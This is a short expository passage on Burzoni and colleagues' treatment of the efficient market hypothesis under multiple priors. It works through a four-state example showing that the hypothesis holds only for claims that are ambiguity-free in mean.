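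Burzoni and colleagues re-examine the efficient market hypothesis in their framework. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that all assets have the same expected return. This holds if everyone ranks contracts by their expected value under one known prior. If people agree on a ranking only when it holds under every prior in a set, the hypothesis may hold under some of the priors and fail under others. Their example has four states with probabilities (p, ½ − p, ¼, ¼), where p lies between 1/6 and 1/3. The only tradable contract has a price of zero, pays 1 in state 1 and costs its holder 1 in state 2. Its expected gain is 2p − ½, which ranges from −1/6 to 1/6 and is zero only at p = ¼. The strong hypothesis holds for claims that are ambiguity-free in mean, which have the same expected value under every prior. In the example, these are the claims that pay the same in states 1 and 2.
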